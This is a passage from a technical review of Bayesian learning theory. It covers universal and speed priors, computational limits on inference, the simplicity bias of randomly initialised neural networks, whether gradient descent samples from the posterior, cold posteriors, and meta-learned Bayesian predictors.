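Schmidhuber's prior has the same guarantee for sequences without randomness. The proof fails for random sources because the program includes the outcomes of random events, and the prior counts every program bit twice. The resulting bound would allow two million bits for a million fair coin tosses, instead of one million. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds for random sources.

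Both priors are computable, but the algorithms that Filan and colleagues describe take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Their paper also uses Putnam's construction to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely. The construction takes a predictor and produces a diagonal sequence on which every prediction is wrong. If a fast approximation existed, its diagonal sequence would also be fast to compute, so the approximation would have to make few errors on it, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to the ideal, because a prior that can predict every sequence in such a class must be too hard to compute to belong to it.

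### Neth's dilemma

Because computable approximations can fail to converge, defenders of the universal prior face what Neth calls a dilemma. They cannot answer the objection about reference machines by appealing to convergence and also answer the objection about uncomputability by appealing to approximations.

The convergence theorem requires that neither prior give zero probability to anything the other gives positive probability. Putnam's construction shows that every computable prior gives zero probability to its own diagonal sequence, and a second approximation may well give that sequence positive probability. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that applies here. If one prior gives positive probability to something the other gives zero probability, it also gives positive probability to the two priors moving toward maximal disagreement as they learn from the same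 data.

For example, suppose one cut-off prior admits programs of up to 50 bits and another admits programs of up to 100. If the data come from a source that needs an 80-bit program, the second prior can learn the source, but the first may never do so.

Speed priors do better. Suppose two copies of Filan and colleagues' variant use different reference machines, and a program that takes n² steps to output the first n symbols of a sequence is 100 bits long on one machine and 120 on the other. After a million symbols, the copies' total losses are at most about 140 and 160 bits, which is less than 0.0002 bits per symbol for each. Both must have given the correct symbol almost all the probability nearly every time, so their predictions nearly always agreed. On random polynomial-time sources, each prior's total divergence from the true probabilities also grows at most logarithmically with the number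 of symbols, so the average disagreement per symbol between the two priors tends to zero.

Neth is therefore right that agreement is not guaranteed on every computable source, but it does follow on average for a large class of sources that can be computed quickly. He accepts that extra requirements can make approximations converge, but objects that they do so by ruling out some computable sequences in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. His dilemma refutes the claim that a usable prior can be universal, but a prior can still work well on everything that takes little enough computation to produce.

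A defender could also say that the ideal gives the learner's real probabilities and that the approximations are only tools to calculate them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense. His doubt clearly applies to a network's implicit prior, which researchers define by the predictions the network actually makes.

Sterkenburg adds that being an approximation to Solomonoff induction means very little. For any computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and limits under which that predictor is the only program that counts. A claim of approximation is therefore informative only if it specifies the machine, the limits and the size of the error. The approximation gap, η, gives the size of the error once the mixture is specified.

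### A million pseudorandom bits

Speed priors limit the time an explanation takes to run. A real learner also has limited time to find the explanation, and cryptography shows how severe this limit can be. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long output. It is secure if no polynomial-time test can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, though most cryptographers assume they do.

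Suppose a learner sees a million bits from a secure generator with a random 128-bit seed, and the generator's code takes 300 bits. The code and seed together make a 428-bit program that prints the data, so the ideal loses at most about 428 bits in total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a related limit of about 1.4 wrong predictions per bit of the program for any computable sequence, or about 600 here.

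At first the ideal also predicts about 0.5 each time. Every new bit eliminates roughly half of the remaining seeds, so after about 128 bits only one is left. "Fair coin tosses" still has the most weight then, because its program is much shorter. But its weight halves with every symbol relative to that of the generator with the right seed, and after about 300 more symbols the generator has more weight. From then on, the ideal predicts almost perfectly.

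A fast predictor never reaches that point. If it could predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, its predictions would distinguish the output from coin tosses. It therefore loses about one bit per symbol, or a million bits in all. This is an average over random seeds, since a program that happened to contain the right seed would be both fast and accurate. Finding the seed by trial would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

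Both speed priors do almost as well as the ideal, because the generator runs quickly and neither prior penalises it much. If the generator takes 2^27 steps to print the million bits, Filan and colleagues' variant loses at most about 455 bits and Schmidhuber's prior about 883. The difficulty is in searching for the program. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's prior can be approximated in polynomial time on a sequence that is itself computable in polynomial time, but the number of steps includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program. The proof treats this factor as a constant, but here it equals 2^856.

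Leonid Levin's universal search looks for the program more directly, by dividing computing time among candidate programs according to their prior weights. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, estimates that finding a source of about 400 bits this way would take around 2^400 times as long as running the solution.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that depends on how much computation an observer can afford. For a time limit T, they consider every program P that can, within T steps, give the probability of a data set and draw samples from the same distribution. They choose the program P* that minimises

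length of P in bits + expected log loss of P on the data.

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, S_T, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The expected loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures what remains unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time observer finds almost no structure and nearly the maximum entropy in the output of a secure generator with a random seed. In the example above, H_T would be about a million bits, while the ordinary Shannon entropy, which ignores computing time, is at most 128 bits.

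The two quantities can be estimated by training neural networks. The simpler method measures the amount of structure learned as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. A stricter method uses the divergence between a student network and the teacher network that generates its training data. The simpler method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets similarly.

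In one experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 cells in a cellular automaton after 48 updates. Each cell is 0 or 1, and a rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The networks learned rule 15 almost immediately, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54, where they learned a large amount of structure. There are only 256 such rules, so these three have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, and program length does not explain the differences.

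More computation can also change which explanation is best. In another experiment with rule 54, one type of network predicted the final row directly and another wrote out the intermediate rows. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and the networks learned more structure as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think the networks were learning the patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The true rule is simpler than the patterns, so a prior based on program length alone would favour it even below that budget, where it was of little use because the networks did not have time to apply it 48 times.

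Limited computation can even make a learner violate Bayes' rule. Under the rule, the joint probability of X and Y is the same whichever a learner predicts first. Finzi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time model can satisfy the rule if it fits a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, in the forward direction. In their experiments with eight updates of the cellular automaton rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to invert, networks reached the lowest possible loss when predicting forward but not backward.

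A network can learn more when its data is ordered in a way that makes prediction harder. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with either the moves or the final board first. The networks that saw the board first had to infer the moves from it, and they had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training, they matched the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on a particular new task, because the structure learned may be irrelevant to it.

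### Why approximation can be as hard as the exact answer

Many Bayesian problems involve no universal prior and only finitely many possibilities, but there can still be too many to sum over. In one of Finzi and colleagues' experiments, networks had to predict the result of four updates of rule 30 while some starting cells were hidden. With h hidden cells, there are 2^h possible starting rows. The networks reached the right loss of h bits, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h.

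Computer scientists have studied this difficulty in Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each variable depends on a few others. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large class of problems, including many in scheduling and logic, that have no known fast method. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the answer is NP-hard too.

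A small example shows why a rough answer can be as hard as an exact one. Suppose 100 fair coins set the values of 100 yes-or-no variables, and a complicated logical formula may or may not be true for some combination of them. Toss one more coin, and suppose the learner is told that one of two things happened:

- The extra coin landed heads and the 100 values make the formula true.
- The extra coin landed tails and all 100 other coins landed heads.

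If k combinations make the formula true, the probability that the extra coin landed heads is k/(k + 1). The probability is zero if no combination works and at least 0.5 if any does. Anyone who could estimate it to within 0.2 could therefore tell whether the formula can be true, which is an NP-hard problem. Simulation does not help when k is small, because almost none of the simulated tosses would match what the learner was told.

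Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that Bayesian inference is often intractable even when approximated. Psychologists had often answered the objection that such inference is too hard for a brain by saying that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout and colleagues argued that a theory of the mind should instead state which restrictions on the problem make inference feasible.

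The same reply applies to neural networks, although these results concern the hardest cases, and a network might do well on typical ones. Cryptography suggests that typical cases can be hard too. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) write in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that very general learning problems, such as learning any circuit of moderate size, are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold. They expect more restricted problems to be easier. So when a network approximates the Bayesian answer well, part of the explanation must be some property of the tasks that makes them manageable.

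### Uncertainty about logical facts

Standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty that comes from a lack of computing time. It requires a coherent learner to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. Each digit of π follows from the definition of π, so the learner would have to be certain of the trillionth digit without calculating it. A person who hasn't calculated that digit would sensibly give each possible value a probability of 0.1. Similarly, a learner that knows a pseudorandom generator's code and seed but has no time to run it should give a probability of about 0.5 to the next bit being 1, although the bit is already determined.

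Garrabrant and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, propose a market-based standard for such learners. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the learner's probability for that statement. Prices change from day to day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The learner is a "logical inductor" if no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

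For instance, suppose the learner prices the statement "this digit of π is 7" at 5 cents for one digit after another. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader who buys every share gains 5 cents per share on average, and the total profit grows without limit. The learner must eventually correct this mistake. If no fast strategy can find a better pattern in the digits, the learner's prices should settle around 10 cents until it can calculate the digits.

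Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable algorithm can meet this standard, although theirs is far too slow for practical use. The standard is weaker than universality because it protects the learner only against polynomial-time strategies. It also allows a logical inductor's prices to stay wrong for any finite number of days, whereas Solomonoff's bound limits the total error in terms of the source's complexity.

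## The bias of an untrained network and what training does to it

The cut-off and speed priors are explicit formulas, but a neural network's initial prior follows from its architecture and the distribution of its random initial parameters. Together, these determine how likely the network is to compute each function before training.

### From random weights to random functions

In 1994 Radford Neal worked out what this prior becomes when a network is very wide. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Each neuron uses its own random weights to turn an input x into a number h(x), and the network's output is the sum

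f(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x),

where the v's are independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ²/n. The output adds up many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The outputs for several different inputs approach a joint normal distribution with covariances

k(x, x′) = σ² × the average of h(x)h(x′) over random neurons.

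A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and k is its kernel. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) reviews proofs that the same limit holds for deep networks, the convolutional networks used on images, and networks with attention, the mechanism inside transformers. The limit requires the parameters to be independent and have finite variance.

In this limit the kernel fully determines the prior. Suppose a network labels 100 inputs "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise. If the outputs are uncorrelated, each of the 2^100 labellings is equally likely, and the network has no bias to help it learn. If every pair of outputs has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all 100 inputs get the same label is 2/101, or about 2 percent, compared with about 1.6 × 10^(-30) when the outputs are uncorrelated.

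The limit is also useful because Bayes' rule has an exact solution for a Gaussian process with normally distributed noise, so researchers can compare trained networks with a Bayesian answer they could not otherwise compute.

### The bias towards simple functions

Real networks have finite width, but researchers can measure their priors by drawing random parameters many times and counting how often each function results. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2023 study of seven yes-or-no inputs, reports 100 million such draws for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons. Each draw gave a function, written as a string of 128 outputs, one for each input combination. The paper approximated Kolmogorov complexity with a measure based on how much Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method, shortens the string.

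Earlier work had found that the probability of a function f obeys a bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(-aK(f)),

up to a constant factor, where a measures the strength of the bias. With a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have, as in the universal prior.

A value of a slightly below 1 makes a large difference because complex functions are numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so those of complexity 100 outnumber those of complexity 50 by 2^50 to one. With a = 1, each complex function is 2^50 times less likely than each simple one, so the two groups have the same total weight. With a = 0.9, each is only 2^45 times less likely, so the complex group has 32 times the weight of the simple group. With a = 0.5, it has about 34 million times the weight.

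Mingard and colleagues varied a by changing σ_w, the spread of the initial weights, in networks of tanh neurons, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Such a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs when the weights are small, but with large weights each layer magnifies the differences between inputs, until similar inputs have almost unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Networks of ReLU neurons, a more common type, kept a strong bias at every spread.

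The researchers then trained tanh networks until they fitted 64 of the 128 input combinations perfectly and tested them on the other 64. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for each setting and target function.

| | σ_w = 1 | σ_w = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of bias | a close to 1 | a below 1 |
| Total prior weight at each level of complexity | Nearly even | Concentrated on complex functions |
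| Function most often found by training | Usually simpler than the target | Usually more complex than the target |
| Error on simple targets | Low | Much higher |
| Error on very complex targets | High | High |

Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. This bias was still too weak, because as complexity increases, the number of functions grows faster than each one's probability falls.

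In another test, Mingard and colleagues excluded functions above a chosen complexity. Error rose steadily as they relaxed the limit for a learner that picked at random among the functions fitting the data. Error hardly changed for the network with σ_w = 1 once the limit was high enough to include the target function. The network could express the more complex functions, but its prior gave them too little weight to affect the error much.

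The prior also predicted the results of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1 percent of the time. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this likelihood by the prior weight at each level of complexity, and the result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks found.

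Larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, showed the same pattern, with errors that grew with the spread of the initial weights and the number of layers. The researchers could not calculate the likelihood in these cases, so the evidence for the same mechanism is indirect.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a function can have a short program and still be very unlikely. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) studies a simplified network that corresponds exactly to logical formulas of the type "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Its prior favours functions with short formulas of this type. The parity function, which checks whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd, takes one line of code, but with seven inputs its shortest formula of this type needs 64 clauses, and the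 network generalises badly on it. What counts as simple for this network therefore depends on the language of these formulas, much as it depends on the reference machine in Solomonoff's prior.

### Zipf's law

The thesis also reports that if we rank functions from most to least likely, a function's probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank. This is Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies, where the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one. The law follows roughly from a = 1, since a function of complexity K has about 2^K functions ranked ahead of it and a probability of about 2^(-K).

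Mingard and his co-workers drew 100 million samples from each of several types of network, including convolutional networks and a transformer. With 20 inputs, the law held for nearly all of the roughly one million possible labellings, except a few of the most probable and the very least probable. With 100 inputs, they could observe only a tiny fraction of the labellings, but the law still predicted the probabilities they saw, including the constant of proportionality, which would be about seven times larger if probability fell as 1/rank^1.1.

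The example of 100 equally correlated inputs shows that a single random quantity shared by all outputs can produce the law. With a correlation of 0.5, every number of "yes" labels from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The two labellings in which all labels agree have a probability of 1/101 each, and the 200 labellings with one odd label have 1/10,100 each. Rank times probability is about 0.02 at the end of both groups. It is still only 0.12 at the last of the 2^100 labellings, although the probability has fallen by 29 orders of magnitude. In the networks Mingard tested, correlations between outputs were about 0.5 or higher.

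However, this prior is nearly useless. It treats all inputs alike, so it can learn only what share of labels are "yes". It makes the same predictions as the learner that treats labels as flips of a coin with unknown bias. Mingard therefore describes Zipf's law as necessary for good learning but not sufficient. What a network can learn also depends on which functions rank first, and the ranking differs between architectures.

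He supports the claim of necessity with a theorem about priors that give each function a probability proportional to 1/rank^α. If α is below 1, some error remains even with unlimited data and the best possible ranking, in which the functions closest to the truth come first. For α = 0.5 and a training set that covers half of all inputs, his formula gives an error of at least 29 percent on the other half. If α is above 1, the learner fails to fit many possible targets. In tanh networks, α fell below 1 as σ_w grew, and test error rose.

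The thesis proves that Solomonoff's universal prior also approaches Zipf's law, for any reference machine. A gruesome machine gives the same curve as an ordinary one, so it is no evidence that networks rank explanations in the right order when they follow the law.

### Why simple functions fill more of the parameter space

The measurements show that random networks tend to compute simple functions, and a counting argument partly explains why. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) consider a wide "student" network learning labels that a narrow "teacher" network could produce. They choose the student by guessing and checking, drawing random parameters until the network fits every training example.

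Suppose each input has 100 numbers, the teacher has 10 hidden neurons and the student has 1,000. Each parameter takes one of 256 values, or 8 bits. The student has 102,001 parameters. It computes the teacher's function if 10 of its neurons copy the teacher's and the output weights of the other 990 are zero. The incoming weights and biases of those 990 neurons can have any values, because nothing they compute reaches the output. This leaves 99,990 parameters free and fixes only 2,011. Fixing 2,011 parameters takes 2,011 × 8 = 16,088 bits, so the probability that a random student matches the teacher, p̃, is at least 2^(-16,088). If all 102,001 parameters had to take specific values, it would be about 2^(-816,000).

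Guessing and checking would come across a copy of the teacher after about 1/p̃ draws. The method thus chooses, in effect, from a list of about 1/p̃ random functions drawn up before it saw the data. A bad function on the list is unlikely to fit many examples. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the chosen function has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples exceeds

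(−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

In this case, about 112,000 training examples guarantee an error below 10 percent with 99 percent confidence. A bound based on all the student's parameters would require about 5.7 million. Doubling the student's width roughly doubles its number of parameters, but increases −log2 p̃ only from 16,088 to 24,088 bits. Extra width increases −log2 p̃ more in deeper networks, because an unneeded neuron can feed into several of the neurons that copy the teacher's, and all of those connections must be zero. Giving every neuron its own scaling parameter makes this increase smaller, because setting that parameter and the neuron's bias to zero switches the neuron off.

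The argument requires a narrow teacher to exist, and it applies to random draws rather than ordinary training. Buzaglo and colleagues also extend it to two-layer networks with continuous weights, provided the teacher's decisions are not too close to the boundary between labels.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs, although small networks can encode small logic circuits. They regard it as an open question whether the bias extends to all short programs. One reason for doubt is that a short program can run for a billion steps, which a network without loops would have to spread across its layers unless there is a shortcut. In this respect, the network's prior may be closer to a speed prior than to Solomonoff's.

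### A bound that allows the inputs to change

Buzaglo and colleagues assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Bushnaq's essay *From SLT to AIT* (2025) derives a bound without this assumption. The bound applies to an exact Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on all parameter settings within a finite box and averages their predictions. A program that may use randomness generates yes-or-no labels from the inputs. The inputs can come from anywhere and can change over time, for example from outdoor to indoor photographs of animals.

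Choose any parameter setting w* and any tolerance ε. Bushnaq shows that over N labels,

expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w* + C + Nε.

Here C is −log2 of the share of the box in which networks give nearly the same answers as w*, meaning that the logarithms of their probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits on every possible input. This bound is the regret rule for mixtures, with a share of volume in place of a prior weight. If the networks in a 2^(-1,000) share of the box match w* to within 0.001 bits, then over 100,000 labels the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w*, or 0.011 bits per label.

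A solution fills more of the box's volume if it has few active parameters, and also if it still works when its parameters are slightly wrong.

The bound still holds when the inputs change because C requires agreement on every input, not just on typical ones. Singular learning theory, the mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, instead measures the volume of networks that do well on average over the training distribution. Requiring agreement on every input leaves a smaller volume and so gives a larger C.

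But the guarantee requires that some w* predict well both before and after the change, and that the learner keep receiving labels and updating. It also limits only the total loss, so all 1,100 bits could fall on the first indoor photographs. A network whose parameters stay fixed after training could keep making the same mistake.

Bushnaq also asks how closely this prior resembles one over programs. Suppose all 1,000-bit programs have equal weight. If a program uses only its first 20 bits, the other 980 can be anything, so all the programs that start with those 20 bits behave the same way and together make up 2^(-20) of the space. This prior favours short programs for the same reason that the network's prior favours narrow teachers.

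He states two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs with limited time and memory could match any network, with an added penalty for describing the architecture. He thinks something like this is true. The second is that a learner using networks could match any such program, with an added penalty for building, inside the network, the machine that runs the program. He thinks this is false in general, because his definition of a network also covers families of polynomials.

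The second conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since both can simulate a computer with limited resources. Bushnaq could not prove it for transformers because he found it difficult to stop unused parameters from interfering with the computation. His constructions penalized each bit of a program more than once. With a penalty of two bits per program bit, a 100-bit program would start with a weight of 2^(-200) instead of 2^(-100).

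### Whether gradient descent samples from the prior

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by guessing and checking. SGD repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on a small random batch of data. The prior of random networks can explain trained ones only if SGD finds each function about as often as its posterior probability under that prior.

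Two papers from 2017 give theoretical reasons why SGD might approximately sample from the Bayesian posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* shows that SGD with a constant step size moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the points it visits approximates the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives a condition for the match to be exact in the limit of small steps. The random noise in the steps would have to be equally strong in every direction, constant throughout the parameter space and of the right overall size.

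Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea by counting functions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run once the network fitted the training set perfectly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They repeated this a million times and also drew a million samples from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process.

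There are 2^100 ways to label the test images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian samples. The two methods' probabilities for the common labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process.

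The researchers found similar agreement with other training methods, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that most of the bias is present before training and that settings such as batch size cause smaller differences.

Similar error rates alone would have been weak evidence. Mingard and colleagues also tested an idealised form of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps on infinitely wide networks. Its average error was 1.69 percent, between those of the other two methods, but about a third of the SGD runs produced labellings that it never did.

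The 2020 experiments used wide networks and fairly easy tasks with two labels. In his 2025 thesis, Mingard explains that the agreement requires the weights before the last layer to stay close to their initial values. A network that learns new features (internal descriptions of its inputs) moves these weights further. He trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found a weaker match. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the test images about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the trained network. A small adjustment to the probabilities cannot account for this difference, and he concludes that the untrained network's prior is not sufficient to explain generalisation.

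Mingard and colleagues likewise expect that much of the progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds. Pretraining on many tasks also gives a network a prior of the second kind, over tasks rather than functions.

A single network would not predict as the mixture does, even if it were sampled perfectly from the posterior. After three heads in the two-coin example, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.735. A learner that samples one explanation from the posterior gives heads a probability of 0.5 in 53 percent of cases and 1 in the other 47 percent. If the next toss is tails, a prediction of 1 incurs an infinite loss. Recovering 0.735 would require averaging the predictions of many samples.

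A trained network sometimes behaves more like the average of samples from the Gaussian process than like a single sample. Mingard's thesis describes a five-layer network in the chaotic regime (σ_w = 5), trained on MNIST. Individual samples had an average error of 41 percent, but the trained network's error was about 10 percent, close to the error of the samples' average prediction. He suggests that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, which suppresses much of the random variation in the initial network.

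### When sharpening the posterior helps

In his simpler experiments, Mingard found that training usually exaggerated the Bayesian preferences, giving even more probability to functions that were already likely. Researchers who work with explicit Bayesian neural networks do something similar on purpose. They write a prior over the parameters θ, approximate the posterior given the data D, and average the predictions. They can then sharpen the posterior by replacing it with

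p(θ | D)^(1/T), rescaled to add up to one,

where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a "cold" posterior has T below 1. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that cold posteriors often predict better, and named this the cold posterior effect.

If the prior and likelihood are right and the inference is exact, no temperature gives a lower expected loss than T = 1. After three heads, for example, cooling to T = 0.5 squares and renormalizes the two posterior weights, changing them from 0.53 and 0.47 to 0.56 and 0.44. The predicted probability of heads falls from 0.735 to 0.721, and the expected loss on the next toss rises by about 0.0008 bits. If cooling consistently improves predictions, then the prior or likelihood is wrong or the inference is inexact.

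The prior is a plausible cause because researchers often choose independent normal distributions for the weights by default. Fortuin notes that in a space with very many dimensions, such a prior puts almost all its probability on a thin spherical shell, which rarely reflects what researchers believe. In Bayesian linear models, a wrong prior is enough to make cooling useful. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that priors which allow more extreme weights reduce the benefit of cooling.

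The likelihood can be wrong too. Suppose a learner assumes that 10 percent of labels are mistakes, when in fact all of them are correct, and compares the true function with a rival that is wrong on one training example. That example should rule the rival out, but the likelihood favours the true function by only 9 to 1. Cooling to T = 0.5 raises the ratio to 81 to 1, which is closer to ruling the rival out. The primer cites evidence that a better model of label noise removes part of the effect, but not all of it.

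Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, creates a related problem because the usual likelihood does not specify how much evidence a copy provides. The primer lists a 2021 paper by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues among those that treat augmentation as the main cause of the effect, but accounting for augmentation does not remove the effect in every model.

The remaining possible cause of the cold posterior effect is inaccurate inference. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) compared several approximations to the posterior on the same network, which classified film reviews. The effect was strong with methods that replace the posterior with a normal distribution, but very mild with methods that draw samples without assuming this shape. Since the network and data were the same, most of the benefit of cooling in this case probably came from correcting a crude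 approximation.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data too loosely. It also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so adjusting the temperature indirectly changes the model's assumptions. When cooling helps despite accurate inference, the changed assumptions suit the data better than the original ones.

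The choice matters most when data are scarce. *On Cold Posteriors* and the other studies above mainly concern fixed data sets, but an agent that learns by trial and error starts with almost no data and has to act on its uncertainty. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on such agents in simplified Atari games, with 50 runs for each, and found that the agents performed better at lower temperatures.

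## Training a network to imitate an exact Bayesian predictor

An untrained network's prior is a by-product of its design. A developer who wants a particular prior can instead generate sequences from it and train a network to predict them. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why the trained network's predictions should be close to those of the mixture predictor for that prior. The method replaces the hard problem of inferring which task produced the data with the easier one of fitting a function from past symbols to probabilities for the next symbol.

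### From log loss to the mixture predictor

The training data come from a two-step process. A generator draws a task τ with probability w(τ), then draws a sequence x from that task. The network sees x but not τ. From its point of view, a sequence x turns up with probability

ξ(x) = the sum over all tasks of w(τ) × τ(x),

where τ(x) is the probability that the task gives to x. This is also the probability that the mixture predictor gives to x.

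Let π(x) be the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its predictions for each symbol in turn. Its log losses on the symbols add up to −log2 π(x), so its average training loss is

the sum over all sequences of ξ(x) × (−log2 π(x)).

This formula depends on the tasks only through ξ. Since −log2 π(x) equals −log2 ξ(x) + log2(ξ(x)/π(x)), the average splits into two parts. The first is the loss of the mixture predictor, known as the entropy of ξ. The second is the average of log2(ξ(x)/π(x)), which is the approximation gap, η. The network doesn't affect the first part, so training can lower the loss only by lowering η. Li and Teng use the same split.

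The last step is to show that η is never negative. For any positive number u, ln u is at most u − 1, with equality only when u = 1. Setting u = π(x)/ξ(x) and averaging over ξ shows that the average of ln(π(x)/ξ(x)) is at most the sum of π(x) minus the sum of ξ(x), which is at most zero. This average is −η in different units, so η is at least zero, and it equals zero only if π(x) = ξ(x) for every sequence that can occur.

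A network with η = 0 also gives the Bayesian answer at each step. Its probability for the next symbol is ξ(past and next symbol)/ξ(past), which equals

the sum over all tasks of [w(τ) × τ(past)/ξ(past)] × (τ's probability for the next symbol).

The term in square brackets is the task's posterior weight.

For the two coins with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, two tosses give two heads with probability 0.325 and each of the other three results with probability 0.225. The mixture predictor loses 1.980 bits on average. A network that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses 2 bits, so its η is 0.020. To remove this gap, the network must give heads a probability of 0.55 on the first toss, 0.591 after a head and 0.5 after a tail.

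### The three conditions

The derivation gives the predictor with the lowest possible average loss. A real network matches this predictor only if the network has enough capacity to represent the mixture, the training method finds the right parameters, and the data are unlimited. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the first two assumptions unrealistic.

Without the third condition, meeting the other two can do harm. On a finite training set, the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the frequencies in that set. A network with ample capacity, trained perfectly on 1,000 different sequences, would give each of them a probability of 1/1,000 and everything else a probability of zero. It would have memorised the data, and its loss on a new sequence would be infinite. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reports that transformers trained on artificial documents with one topic each behaved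 like a predictor specialised to the training data when that data had little diversity. With high diversity, they came to behave like a predictor that learns from the current document.

Networks trained on simple sources come close to the ideal in practice. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs on flips of coins with many biases. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the exact predictor's, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails, which is all the information the exact predictor needs.

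A harder test is a coin whose bias changes at unknown times, because the predictor must infer both the current bias and when it last changed. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on such sequences. The networks closely matched the exact algorithm, and both quickly discarded old evidence after a change.

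### Prior-fitted networks and compression

Samuel Müller and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for data analysis, the prior-data fitted network. The designer writes a program that generates artificial data sets, and a transformer learns to predict missing answers in them. The trained transformer takes a real data set as input and returns predictions in a single pass. The 2026 review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* lists classifying rows in tables among the method's applications.

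This method is attractive because sampling from a prior is often much easier than computing with it. For example, a designer may expect a patient's outcome to depend on only a few of 50 measurements. A short program can generate artificial patients for whom this is true, while an exact Bayesian calculation might have to consider all of the roughly one quadrillion possible subsets of the measurements. But the method does not help with choosing the prior. If outcomes depend on most of the measurements, even a perfectly trained network will predict from the wrong assumption.

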